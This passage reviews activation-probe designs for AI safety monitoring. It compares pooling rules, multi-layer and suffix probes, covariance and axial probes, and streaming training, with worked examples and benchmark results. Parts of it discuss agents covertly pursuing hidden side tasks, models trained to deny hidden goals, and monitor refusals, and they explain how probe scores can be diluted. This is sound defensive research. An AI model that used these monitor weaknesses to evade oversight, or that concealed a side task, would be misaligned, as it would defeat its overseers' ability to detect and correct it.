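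Cunningham, Peng and colleagues designed the EMA rule for long inputs. They train a mean-pooled linear probe and change only how they combine its scores afterwards. With *α* = 0.5, the value they use, each token counts half as much as the one after it, so the latest four tokens carry about 94% of the weight. One high score can therefore raise the average considerably, for example from −1 to +2 when a single token scores +5 among tokens at −1.

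Cunningham, Peng and colleagues apply the sigmoid function to each token's score before averaging, while Kramár and colleagues average the raw scores. The sigmoid limits the effect of outliers by capping each token's contribution at 1. If one token scores +50 and another scores −1, the raw average is 24.5, but the average after the sigmoid is 0.63, practically the same as if the first token had scored +5.

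The maximum of rolling means is high only when the average score over some stretch of text is high, and McKenzie and colleagues set that stretch to 40 tokens. As far as they know, they were the first to use this rule and the softmax rule in activation probing, although Kramár and colleagues note that text classifiers had long taken maxima over short windows.

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe keeps the MLP and heads of their attention probe but replaces each head's weighted average with its highest value at any token, so harmless tokens can't dilute a harmful one. Different heads can take their values from different tokens, which lets the probe combine evidence from distant parts of a prompt.

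The rolling attention probe from the same paper averages within windows of 10 tokens, using attention weights, and takes the maximum over all windows:

*z* = maxₜ [ Σⱼ *α*ⱼ *v*ⱼ / Σⱼ *α*ⱼ ], with both sums over the 10 tokens ending at *t*

Here *v*ⱼ is the value of token *j*. The weights *α*ⱼ come from a softmax over the whole text, but the softmax's denominator cancels because it appears in both the top and bottom of the fraction. Each window's average therefore depends only on the activations of its own 10 tokens. Adding 100,000 harmless tokens after a harmful passage can't lower that passage's score, whereas it can with an ordinary attention probe.

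Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to search for new designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 variants. An early result was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. The final design computes a set of features for each token and multiplies each feature by a learned positive factor that depends on the token. It then takes the highest and lowest values of each feature across the text, and a linear layer turns these into the score. Including the lowest values lets the probe react to the strongest sign in either direction.

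Developers can train a probe with one pooling rule and deploy it with another. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues do this with an exponential moving average (EMA), and Kramár and colleagues test probes trained with attention weights but evaluated with maxima. One reason to avoid a maximum in training is that only the highest-scoring token in each sequence then affects the update to a head, whereas with an average every token does. Changing the rule also changes the distribution of scores, so the developer has to set the threshold using the deployment rule.

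### One passage under seven pooling rules

Suppose a text contains 20 consecutive harmful tokens, each with a value of +5 and an attention logit of 4. All other tokens have a value of −1 and a logit of 0. The rules without attention use these values as *s*ⱼ, and a score above 0 counts as a detection.

In a text of 1,000 tokens, the mean is (20 × 5 − 980 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.88, so the probe misses the passage. The attention probe gives each harmful token a relative weight of *e*⁴ ≈ 54.6 and each harmless token a weight of 1. The harmful tokens have a total weight of 1,092 and the harmless ones 980, so the score is (1,092 × 5 − 980) / (1,092 + 980) ≈ +2.2. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the harmless tokens have a total weight of 9,980, and the attention probe's score falls to about −0.4.

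| Pooling rule | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.88 | −0.99 |
| Softmax, temperature 5 | −0.62 | −0.96 |
| Attention | +2.2 | −0.4 |
| Maximum of rolling means, 40 tokens | +2 | +2 |
| Maximum of rolling means, 10 tokens | +5 | +5 |
| EMA, *α* = 0.5 | +5 | +5 |
| MultiMax, one head | +5 | +5 |

The rolling attention probe would also score +5, because some window contains only harmful tokens. The rolling mean reaches only +2 because even the best 40-token window is half harmless text.

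The attention probe detects the passage as long as the text has fewer than about 5,460 other tokens. That limit follows from the harmful tokens' logits of 4, and larger logits would raise it. Kramár and colleagues test probes on prompts that average more than 900,000 tokens. In a text of that length, the probe would still score above zero if the harmful tokens had logits above roughly 9.1. Training on short texts does little to push logits that high, since smaller ones already separate the training examples.

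The result also depends on where the harmful tokens are. If they were scattered more than 10 tokens apart, the mean and attention scores would stay the same and MultiMax would still give +5, but the best 10-token window would contain only one harmful token and average −0.4. A rolling window is therefore better suited to harm in a continuous passage, such as a dangerous request hidden in a long document, than to a plan spread thinly over a conversation.

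### The price of taking a maximum

A maximum ignores harmless text, but each additional window is another opportunity for a false alarm. Suppose that each window in a harmless text has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, and that a text has about as many windows as tokens. The chance that at least one window triggers an alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

The chance of flagging a harmless text is about 10% at 10,000 tokens and 99.99% at 900,000 tokens. To keep the false positive rate at 1% for 900,000-token texts, the rate per window would have to be about 1 in 90 million.

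The estimate is too pessimistic because real windows aren't independent. Two neighbouring 10-token windows share nine tokens, so false alarms tend to come in clusters. If only one window in ten counted as a separate chance of a false alarm, the rate for 900,000 tokens would be 59%, which is still unusable. The calculation also ignores differences between texts. A long file of harmless security code may contain many passages that look harmful, while a novel of the same length may contain none.

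Each MultiMax head has the same problem. If a head's values on harmless tokens were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest would average about 3.2 over 1,000 tokens and 4.9 over 1,000,000. With 10 such heads, the score of a harmless text would rise by about 16 points from length alone. A threshold that rises with length would prevent the extra false alarms, but it would miss weaker harmful passages in long texts. By contrast, the mean over harmless tokens becomes more stable as the text gets longer.

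### Using several layers

A linear probe can use every layer by joining the layers' activations into one long vector. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where the score of token *t* is

*z*ₜ = Σₗ (*w*ₗ · *x*ₗ,ₜ) + *b*

with a separate set of weights *w*ₗ for each layer *l*. For the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B this makes 32,769 parameters. The probe is still linear, but it can represent more than a probe on one layer can. Since each layer adds to the token's vector, a probe with weights *w* on layer 9 and −*w* on layer 8 measures what layer 9 added in the direction *w*. A probe that uses only layer 9 sees the total and can't separate the addition from what was there before.

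*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026), a paper on detecting statements that a model believes to be false, describes a larger span and a higher capacity as two separate ways to scale up a linear probe. Its simplest multi-layer design trains an independent probe on each of six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, and averages the results. The design drops any layer whose probe has a training loss of 0.6 or more, because a probe that always answers 50% has a loss of about 0.69, and a probe with a loss near that value has learned almost nothing. All six layers met this threshold in the final probes. Because the probes are trained separately, they can't learn to subtract one layer from another.

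Each layer a probe uses adds to the storage needed to save activations to disk. Kramár and colleagues suggest this is why Cunningham, Wei and colleagues recompute activations during training instead of saving them.

### Suffix probes

A suffix probe relies on the language model to do the pooling. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues append a question to the input, asking whether it contains harmful biological information, and train a linear probe on the activation of the last token:

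*z* = *w* · *x*ₙ + *b*

where *n* now counts the tokens of the question too. To process the question, the model's own attention layers draw on the relevant parts of the input, so the last activation should contain much of the information the probe needs. The probe has only 2,049 parameters, but the calculation as a whole is highly expressive because it includes the language model. It also costs more than the other linear designs, since the model has to process tokens it would otherwise never see. If the developer wants to detect a different kind of harm, a new question requires another run.

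In a related method, Hollinsworth and colleagues append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and write the model's answer in advance, once as "Yes." and once as "No." They then take the difference between the probe's scores for the two versions. If a topic or writing style raises both scores by the same amount, the difference removes its effect. A developer could do the same with a question about harmful content, but would have to process two versions of the ending.

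### Covariance and axial probes

Covariance pooling uses how features vary together across a text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* credits Dooms and colleagues with introducing it. Hollinsworth and colleagues adapted a version of the idea from unpublished code by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Their probe joins the activations of six layers at each token and projects them down to a vector *g*ₜ of 64 numbers. It then computes

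*C* = (1/*n*) Σₜ (*g*ₜ − *ḡ*)(*g*ₜ − *ḡ*)ᵀ

where *ḡ* is the average of *g*ₜ over the text. Each entry of this 64 × 64 table shows whether two features tend to rise and fall together. After steps that stabilise the table, including a matrix square root, the probe extracts 256 learned combinations of its entries. A linear classifier combines these with 64 numbers from an ordinary average.

Texts P and Q have identical average activations, but the features *a* and *b* always occur together in P, with a covariance of +0.25, and never occur together in Q, with a covariance of −0.25. A weighted sum of the covariances can therefore separate the two texts. The probe ignores the order of the activations, since rearranging them changes neither the average nor the covariance.

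The axial probe is the most expressive design in *Telling FIBS*. It is a small transformer, the same type of neural network as a language model. Its input is a grid of activations, with one row per token and one column for each of six layers. A shared projection reduces each activation to 256 numbers, and four blocks then process the grid. In each block, every position gathers information first from the same layer at earlier tokens, then from the other layers at the same token. The score comes from an extra column at the final token.

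The axial probe can combine information from several tokens at each position in this grid before it computes a score, which the attention probes described earlier can't do. In those probes, a token's relative weight depends only on its own activation. The axial probe could in principle learn that a question about a chemical matters only if an earlier sentence mentioned a crowded building, even when no single activation combines the two facts. With 500 tokens and six layers, splitting attention into two directions means that each block compares about 1.5 million pairs of positions, instead of the 9 million it would compare if every position attended to every other.

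The parameter counts of these designs differ by a factor of more than 3,000 at *d* = 2,048.

| Probe | Nonlinear within a token | Pooling across tokens | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | no | mean, EMA, softmax or rolling mean | 1 | 2,049 |
| Suffix | no | done by the language model | 1 | 2,049 |
| Attention, 1 head | no | learned | 1 | 4,097 |
| Linear, all layers | no | mean or moving average | 16 | 32,769 |
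| MLP, 100 hidden units | yes | mean | 1 | 205,001 |
| MultiMax, 10 heads after an MLP | yes | maximum for each head | 1 | about 216,000 |
| Attention, 10 heads after an MLP | yes | learned | 1 | about 217,000 |
| Covariance | yes | mean and covariance | 6 | 1,606,017 |
| Axial | yes | learned, over tokens and layers | 6 | 6,823,681 |

Parameter count is only a rough guide to expressiveness. EMA and mean pooling both have 2,049 parameters but classify the 20-token passage in opposite ways, and a suffix probe's small parameter count doesn't include the language model's computation. Even the axial probe has less than 1% as many parameters as a billion-parameter model.

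### Training a probe to score text as it arrives

A safeguard that monitors a model's answer while the model writes it has to produce a score after every token, but its training labels usually describe the whole exchange (the user's prompt and the model's reply). Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory equipment. The first goes on to give dangerous instructions and is labelled 1, while the second stays harmless and is labelled 0. If training applies each label to every token equally, the loss pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, even though the correct answer there is close to 0.

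Cunningham, Wei and colleagues change the training procedure in two ways to solve this. First, they smooth the scores by averaging each token's score with those of the 15 before it:

*z̄*ₜ = (1/*M*) (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁), with *M* = 16

The subscript *m* is the window size *M*. A lone token at +5 among tokens at −1 produces a smoothed score of only −0.63, so it can't trigger a flag by itself. Scoring starts at the sixteenth token. If a training text has fewer than 16 tokens, the procedure averages them all and makes one prediction.

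Second, they weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe considers the text up to that point:

loss = Σₜ *ω*ₜ · BCE(*y*, *σ*(*z̄*ₜ)), with *ω*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(*z̄*ₖ/*τ*)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy loss, *y* is the label of the exchange, and *σ* is the sigmoid function. The temperature *τ* works like *φ* in the softmax rule, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set it to 1.

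Suppose a harmful exchange has 100 scored positions, and a probe gives −4 to the 80 in the harmless opening and +3 to the 20 that contain the harm, as a developer would want. With equal weights, the average loss would be 3.22, nearly all of it from the opening, and training would push the probe to raise its scores there. With the softmax weights, the opening gets only 0.4% of the total weight, and the loss is 0.063. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless while adding very little to the loss.

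In a harmless exchange, the same weights heavily penalize false alarms. If 99 positions score −4 and one scores +3, the loss is 0.05 with equal weights but 2.80 with softmax weights, which put 92% of the total weight on the one mistake. This matches how the safeguard operates, because one flag during the reply blocks everything that follows.

If the weights depended on the score's absolute value, the opening in the harmful example would get about 92% of the weight, and training would again penalise the probe for correctly scoring that opening as harmless.

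The method resembles the softmax pooling of McKenzie and colleagues, but it applies the weights to the losses at each position, while softmax pooling applies them to the scores and makes one prediction per text. A weakness of the method is that a harmful exchange has a low loss if the probe confidently scores any part of it as harmful, even if that part is harmless. The probe can therefore get a low loss by detecting an accidental feature of the harmful training texts, like the full stops mentioned earlier.

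When running the probe, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replace the 16-token average with an exponential moving average (EMA), which stores one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. They did not try training with the EMA, since the sliding window performed well and was easy to implement.

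## Do MLP and attention probes detect better than linear ones, and how much data do they need?

When training and test texts come from the same source, MLP and attention probes usually detect better than a linear probe, typically by a few hundredths of AUROC. The gain looks several times larger against an untuned linear probe. When the test texts are very different from the training texts, the best design depends on the language model, and sometimes the linear probe is best.

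Most studies change nonlinearity, pooling and span together, so it is rarely clear which one produced a gain. There is clearer evidence that probes can keep improving beyond 100,000 training examples, but that a handful of harmful examples can be enough for a usable detector on an easy task.

### Public classification tasks and a weak linear baseline

Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on 12 public text-classification tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, such as judging whether an action is moral or whether a news article is about politics. The probes used activations from Gemma-2 9B, an open Google model. The researchers trained each design 100 times per task, with a different random seed each time, and recorded the median AUROC. Their attention probe was the large version, with an MLP before 10 attention heads.

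They had two linear baselines. One was a linear probe they trained with the same code as their other designs. The other was Kantamneni and colleagues' published results on the same language model for logistic regression, the standard statistical method for fitting a linear classifier. The table shows the nine tasks they report individually.

| Task | Attention probe | Logistic regression | Their own linear probe |
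|---|---|---|---|
| Short description or not | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Virtue ethics | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Deontology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| News: technology | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| News: politics | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| News: entertainment | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Justice | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Commonsense morality | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Median | 0.983 | 0.951 | 0.814 |

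The attention probe leads logistic regression by 0.032 and the researchers' own linear probe by 0.169. Both baselines are linear, so a developer who had only the weaker one would overestimate the benefit of the attention probe about fivefold. On virtue ethics, the apparent gain would be 0.33 instead of 0.01. (The paper's running text gives slightly lower medians, 0.975 and 0.944, with almost the same gap between the attention probe and logistic regression.)

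Kramár and colleagues attribute the weak result to their training setup, whose learning rate (the size of each optimiser step), batch size and regularisation (a penalty on large weights) they had tuned for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters. They therefore used the published logistic regression as their reference for linear probes. The two linear baselines may also pool tokens differently, in which case tuning explains only part of the gap.

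Most of the attention probe's advantage comes from a few tasks. It beats logistic regression by 0.11 on commonsense morality and by 0.04 or less on the other eight tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues had earlier reached 0.86 on commonsense morality, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that their own probe did better because it has an MLP before its attention heads. Nonlinearity would then be the main source of the gain, but they did not test an MLP probe without attention on these tasks, so the explanation remains a guess.

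More elaborate designs did no better here. The final AlphaEvolve design also scored 0.983, and designs that take maxima over single tokens or short windows scored between 0.970 and 0.979. Those designs protect against long harmless passages, and these tasks draw training and test texts from the same collections. Kramár and colleagues conclude that plain attention probes may be the best choice when a detector's inputs will resemble its training data.

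### The FIBS comparison of four probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI compared how well four probe designs detect statements that the model itself believes to be false, using nine language models and a much larger dataset. Their training data, called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, half of which end with a falsehood. About three quarters of the conversations come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a prewritten reply. For this question, the reply "Yes" is false if the earlier answer was dishonest and true if it was honest. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

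The four probes use the same six layers but different tokens. The linear and MLP probes each average six single-layer classifiers and read only the last token of the reply. The MLP has 256 hidden units. The covariance and axial probes combine the layers and read every token of the final question and reply. The question comes after the conversation, as with a suffix probe, so the linear probe in this study is probably stronger than one that averages over the original text.

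The main test was on AI agents, language models that use software tools to complete a task over many steps. In some test runs, the researchers also told the agent to do a second task that the user had not requested. Another language model, acting as a judge, marked the first step that served the second task. That step and all later ones counted as positive, while earlier steps and all steps of honest runs counted as negative. After each step, the researchers asked a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and used the difference between the probe's outputs for "No." and "Yes." as the score. One set of runs, SHADE-Arena, covers 14 scenarios with 700 runs per language model. The other, BashArena, has 3,140 runs for each of the three largest models.

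On SHADE-Arena, every probe performed far worse on the smallest model of each family. On the larger models, the four probe designs were within 0.05 AUROC of each other, except on Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI. There, the covariance and axial probes reached 0.98, the MLP probe 0.94 and the linear probe 0.89.

Differences were much larger at a low FPR. The table gives the percentage of positive SHADE-Arena steps that each probe caught at 1% FPR for the three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3.

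| Language model | Linear | MLP | Covariance | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7 | 23.2 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 38.6 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 29.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4 | 30.5 | 64.5 | 61.2 |

The covariance probe caught the most steps on five of the nine models, the axial probe on two, and the MLP and linear probes on one each. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend the covariance or axial probe, and the results on Kimi K3 strongly support this. But on Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probe caught about 50% more steps than either. The researchers trained each probe with a single seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also set each threshold using the negative steps in the test runs, so the results don't show how well a threshold chosen in advance would have worked.

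A probe's parameter count doesn't explain these results. On Kimi K3, the six MLPs together have about 11.0 million parameters, the axial probe 8.1 million and the covariance probe 5.5 million, yet the MLP probe caught half as many steps as the other two. The axial and covariance probes' advantage on that model probably comes from reading more tokens or from combining layers. The study can't separate these, because it has no linear probe that reads the whole question and reply. Kimi K3 also keeps its earlier reasoning in the text that probes read, but that doesn't explain the advantage, because the covariance and axial probes still had none on Nemotron-3 when its earlier reasoning was kept too.

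### How tuning and validation affected the FIBS results

Hollinsworth and colleagues tuned all four designs, which makes their comparison fairer than one with an untuned baseline. They used activations from Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Alibaba model in their study, and tried 16 combinations of optimiser, learning rate, schedule and regularisation for the linear probe and 32 for each of the other designs. All four did best with the highest learning rate in the search, so the best rate may be higher still. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the lowest tried, the linear probe's validation loss was 0.620, little better than the loss of about 0.69 from always predicting 50%. It fell to 0.339 at a rate of 0.005 and was still falling.

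The researchers therefore expect that a wider search would have improved the linear and MLP probes. They partly made up for the limited search by training the final linear and MLP probes for up to six passes over the data, compared with one pass in the search and up to four for the other designs.

They then used the settings from Qwen for every language model. These settings were nearly optimal in seven of the eight cases they checked. The exception was the MLP probe on Kimi K3, where they gave a validation AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.946 for the best settings in the search. Tuning may therefore partly explain why the MLP probe did poorly on Kimi K3.

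The validation data also did not predict the results on agents. It came from the same 28 sources as the training data, and it gave the following ranking on Nemotron-3 Ultra.

| Probe | Validation AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR on SHADE-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Axial | 0.999 | 29.9% |
| Covariance | 0.998 | 29.1% |
| MLP | 0.982 | 39.2% |
| Linear | 0.969 | 45.6% |

A developer who chose the probe with the highest validation score would have picked the axial probe, which caught a third fewer steps than the linear one. The covariance probe had a validation AUROC of at least 0.997 on all three models where the researchers ran the search, but its TPR on agents ranged from 29% to 73%.

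The other tests in the study used statements that nobody can recognise as false from the text alone. In one test, the language model gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question ten times out of ten, then switched after the researchers hinted at a different answer. The covariance and axial probes consistently detected these switches better than the linear and MLP probes. In another test, the models answered politically sensitive questions. All four probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, so more expressive probes could hardly improve on those scores.

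In the last of these tests, eight fine-tuned models each had a hidden goal that they had learned to deny. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, and a baseline with no trained parameters had 0.913. The baseline compared how likely the model was to answer "Yes" and "No" when asked about its honesty. So a developer who can ask the language model a question should include its direct answer in the comparison before training any probe.

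### Probes and text monitors in the FIBS study

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their probes with monitors. Each monitor was a language model prompted to read the agent's actions up to a given step, without its private reasoning, and give a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The table compares the covariance probe on BashArena with the best result from three monitors: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and the agent's own language model judging its own run. The probe and the monitors scored the same steps.

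| Agent | Best monitor AUROC | Probe AUROC | Best monitor TPR at 1% FPR | Probe TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.976 | 0.980 | 42% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.978 | 0.991 | 76% | 92% |

The probe did better in every comparison in the table. The SHADE-Arena results were closer on Kimi K3, where GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of the positive steps at a 1% false positive rate and the covariance probe caught 64.5%.

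The comparison favoured the probe, partly because a monitor that gives the top score of 100 to more than 1% of harmless steps can't reach an FPR of 1% at any threshold that flags anything. On 4.6% to 11.9% of the harmless BashArena steps, either GPT-6.1 Sol gave a score of 100 or its provider blocked the request, so its TPR at 1% FPR was zero. A probe rarely has this problem because its score is continuous. Asking a monitor for a finer score might close part of the gap.

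Some monitors also refused to judge steps that looked dangerous. Claude Opus 5.5, which was used only on SHADE-Arena, refused about half of the positive steps and 5% of the negative ones from Qwen3.5-397B. Refusals counted as maximum suspicion, so refusals on negative steps alone pushed its false positive rate above 1%.

The wording of the question also affects the results. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried three wordings on the test runs themselves and used a more specific one for BashArena, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" On Qwen3.5-397B, this wording raised the probes' AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06, but the covariance probe beat the best monitor by only 0.004. With the SHADE-Arena wording, the probe would probably have had a lower AUROC than the monitor. The probe's much larger lead in TPR at 1% FPR is better evidence that it outperforms the monitor.

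### What nonlinearity adds

One comparison in the FIBS study isolates the effect of nonlinearity, because the linear and MLP probes read the same token from the same layers. At 1% FPR on SHADE-Arena, the MLP caught more steps on Nemotron-3 Nano, Nemotron-3 Super and Kimi K3, by 4.5, 12.5 and 14.1 percentage points respectively. It caught 6.4 points fewer on Nemotron-3 Ultra, and on the smallest Qwen model both probes caught less than 5%. Nonlinearity within a token often helps, but not reliably enough to assume it will help on a given model.

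A polynomial probe adds nonlinearity in controlled steps. Kramár and colleagues mention work by Oldfield and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Linear Probes*, in which each additional polynomial term makes the probe more expressive and more expensive. With terms up to degree two, the score of one activation is

*z* = *c* + *w* · *x* + Σᵣₛ *W*ᵣₛ *x*ᵣ *x*ₛ

where the last sum runs over pairs of entries of the activation. Without the last sum, this is a linear probe. With it, the probe can solve the antivirus example, because *a* + *b* − 2*ab* is 1 when exactly one of the two features is present and 0 otherwise. A full set of pairs for an activation with 2,048 entries needs about 2.1 million weights, so a designer would normally restrict them in some way.

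The degree-two probe also shows that nonlinearity and pooling can be the same thing under two names. Averaging its scores over the *n* tokens of a text gives

(1/*n*) Σⱼ Σᵣₛ *W*ᵣₛ *x*ⱼᵣ *x*ⱼₛ = Σᵣₛ *W*ᵣₛ [(1/*n*) Σⱼ *x*ⱼᵣ *x*ⱼₛ]

plus the linear part. The left side applies a nonlinear function to each token and then takes a plain average. The right side pools the products of features over the text and then applies a weighted sum, which is close to what the covariance probe does. If the covariance probe beats a linear probe, a researcher could fairly credit either its pooling or its nonlinearity.

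### What pooling adds

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scoring function linear and changes only how training combines the scores. The probe detects requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. It builds on the streaming design of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, which averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and uses softmax weights to concentrate the training loss on the highest-scoring windows. According to He and colleagues, probes with this design rely on a few alarming words, so they flag harmless expert discussions that mention a dangerous substance.

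Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring windows into one score for the whole exchange and computes the loss from that score. For harmless exchanges, they also add a small penalty on the variance of the window scores, which discourages isolated spikes. They leave the penalty out for harmful exchanges because harm can occur in several separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration. Applying it to harmful exchanges as well made detection worse.

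A single token can raise all eight windows in the eight-window rule, which is meant to require several pieces of evidence, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. If one token in a harmless text scores +31 and every other token scores −1, each of the 16 windows containing that token averages +1. The average of the best eight windows is then also +1, the same as the highest single window average.

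The rule still changes training because it penalises this mistake more heavily. For a text with 100 windows, 16 at +1 and 84 at −1, the new loss is 1.31, compared with 0.90 under the softmax weights. The variance penalty adds less than 0.01 at the paper's setting of 0.01. The improvement may therefore come more from the heavier penalty on false alarms than from requiring several pieces of evidence.

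The gains were large on long texts. On biological content, He et al. removed 31.2% of the error left by a baseline with an AUROC of 0.974, which gives about 0.982. The TPR at 1% FPR rose by 35.55% relative to strong streaming baselines. On chemical content, the new probe's log-space AUROC exceeded the original streaming probe's by 4.0 points on Llama-3.1, 7.9 on Qwen3 and 1.6 on Gemma-2. The new probe also beat mean-pooled, attention and rolling attention probes in both domains.

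On a more general set of high-stakes conversations, the method gained only 0.3 to 1.1 points over the original streaming probe and was up to 1.4 points behind the best baseline. Those conversations average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 in the weapons data, and a pooling rule can make less difference in short texts. The researchers also point out that the general dataset defines its categories more loosely.

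### What the choice of activations adds

A developer can also change which part of a layer the probe reads. Each layer of a language model has two components that add to a token's vector, an attention component and an MLP component. (These belong to the language model and have nothing to do with attention probes and MLP probes.) If *a*ₗ and *m*ₗ are the vectors that they add at layer *l*, then

*x*ₗ = *x*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

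Most probes read the residual stream *x*ₗ, which is the running total. He et al. found that probes on the attention component *a*ₗ or the MLP component *m*ₗ consistently did better. A linear probe on all layers can recover the sum *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ by subtraction, but it can't separate them. If the attention component adds a sign of harm and the MLP component partly cancels it, a probe that reads *a*ₗ still gets the full signal.

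This makes the probe more accurate without adding any nonlinearity. The better component varied by content type, and the researchers chose it by measured performance, using attention outputs for biological and general content and MLP outputs for chemical content. Trying both components is another form of tuning, so a fair comparison would allow every design the same choice.

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence for reading several layers. Its detector, SIREN, uses linear probes to find individual entries of the activations that respond to harmful content, and combines them across layers with learned layer weights. SIREN substantially outperformed open external classifiers on several benchmarks with 250 times fewer trainable parameters, not counting the language model that computes the activations. The comparison doesn't show how much the extra layers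 contributed, since the external classifiers differ from SIREN in many other ways.

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, an OpenAI study of GPT-4o, Tillman and Mossing (2025) kept a linear classifier but gave it different inputs. One input came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns, without labels, to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large list. Theirs had about 512,000 features and used 64 per token. They took each feature's highest value across the text, kept the about 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

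The autoencoder-based detector worked better than logistic regression on raw activations. The autoencoder makes the detector nonlinear because it sets features below a threshold to zero, but training the autoencoder requires no harmful examples. Taking the maximum over tokens may matter just as much, since Tillman and Mossing report that earlier studies found little or no benefit from autoencoder features unless they took maxima.

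Their best method, when the extra computation is acceptable, was to ask the language model a question about the text and train a linear probe on its activations. For example, they asked whether a passage contained violence and trained the probe on the activation just before the model's answer. This worked better than probes without a question, especially with few training examples and on texts unlike the training data, such as passages in other languages. As with a suffix probe, most of the expressiveness comes from the language model, so the probe has less to learn.

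### How many examples a probe needs

Probes can keep improving with more data even when the training set is already large. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on random samples of FIBS from about 3,000 rows, or roughly 107 per source, to the full 152,980. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving at the full size on all three of their largest models. A probe can also have more parameters than training examples and still work on new texts of the same kind. On Kimi K3, the axial probe has about 53 parameters for every training example, yet it reached a validation AUROC above 0.998. Hollinsworth and colleagues tuned their settings on the full dataset and reused them at every size, so probes trained on a few thousand rows could probably have done better.

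Developers often have few harmful examples but can collect thousands of harmless ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra harmless examples help. They trained 13 probe variants, including linear and attention probes, to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. They trained each variant twice, once on equal numbers of positive and negative examples and once on the same positives with all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The table shows the average change from using all the negatives, for the five variants with the highest AUROC.

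| Test data | Positive training examples | Change in AUROC | Change in TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages (trained on emails) | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages (trained on emails) | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

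The extra negatives helped most when there were no more than 10 positives. A simple probe shows why the benefit is limited. Suppose the probe's weights are the average positive activation minus the average negative one, and each entry of an activation varies around its class average with variance σ². The variance of the error in each weight is then

σ² (1/*n*₊ + 1/*n*₋)

where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With five of each, this is 0.40σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives, it is 0.20σ², the same as with 10 of each. So for this probe, even unlimited negatives are worth only as much as doubling a balanced training set. Once a developer has 100 positives, the error is already small, and halving it makes little difference.

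The extra harmless examples lowered the TPR at 1% FPR on text messages, which differ from the emails in training. This is probably because they taught the probe more about ordinary emails, which helps little with texts. To get the full benefit, developers should collect harmless examples from the traffic that the detector will see.

Synthetic positives can also help. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a small OpenAI model write new spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and the TPR at 1% FPR by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Performance fell with 10 or 20 times as many positives, and some of the generated emails were nearly identical. A probe trained mostly on generated emails probably learns the style of the model that wrote them.

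The study also found that probes on larger language models generally needed fewer positive examples, which fits the poor results for the smallest models in the FIBS comparison. But spam is an easy concept for a language model, as the researchers note, and a subtler harm could require many more examples.

### How to compare probes fairly

Developers should train the linear probe first and tune it as much as the others. Its training problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the best weights without a learning-rate search, but the regularisation strength still has to be tuned by search. Using the same software, Tillman and Mossing got their best results on raw activations with a penalty 1,000 times stronger than the one Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed for their linear probes. If the best value is at the edge of the range, as with the learning rates in the FIBS study, developers should widen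 the range and search again. The same applies to the choice of layer and component.

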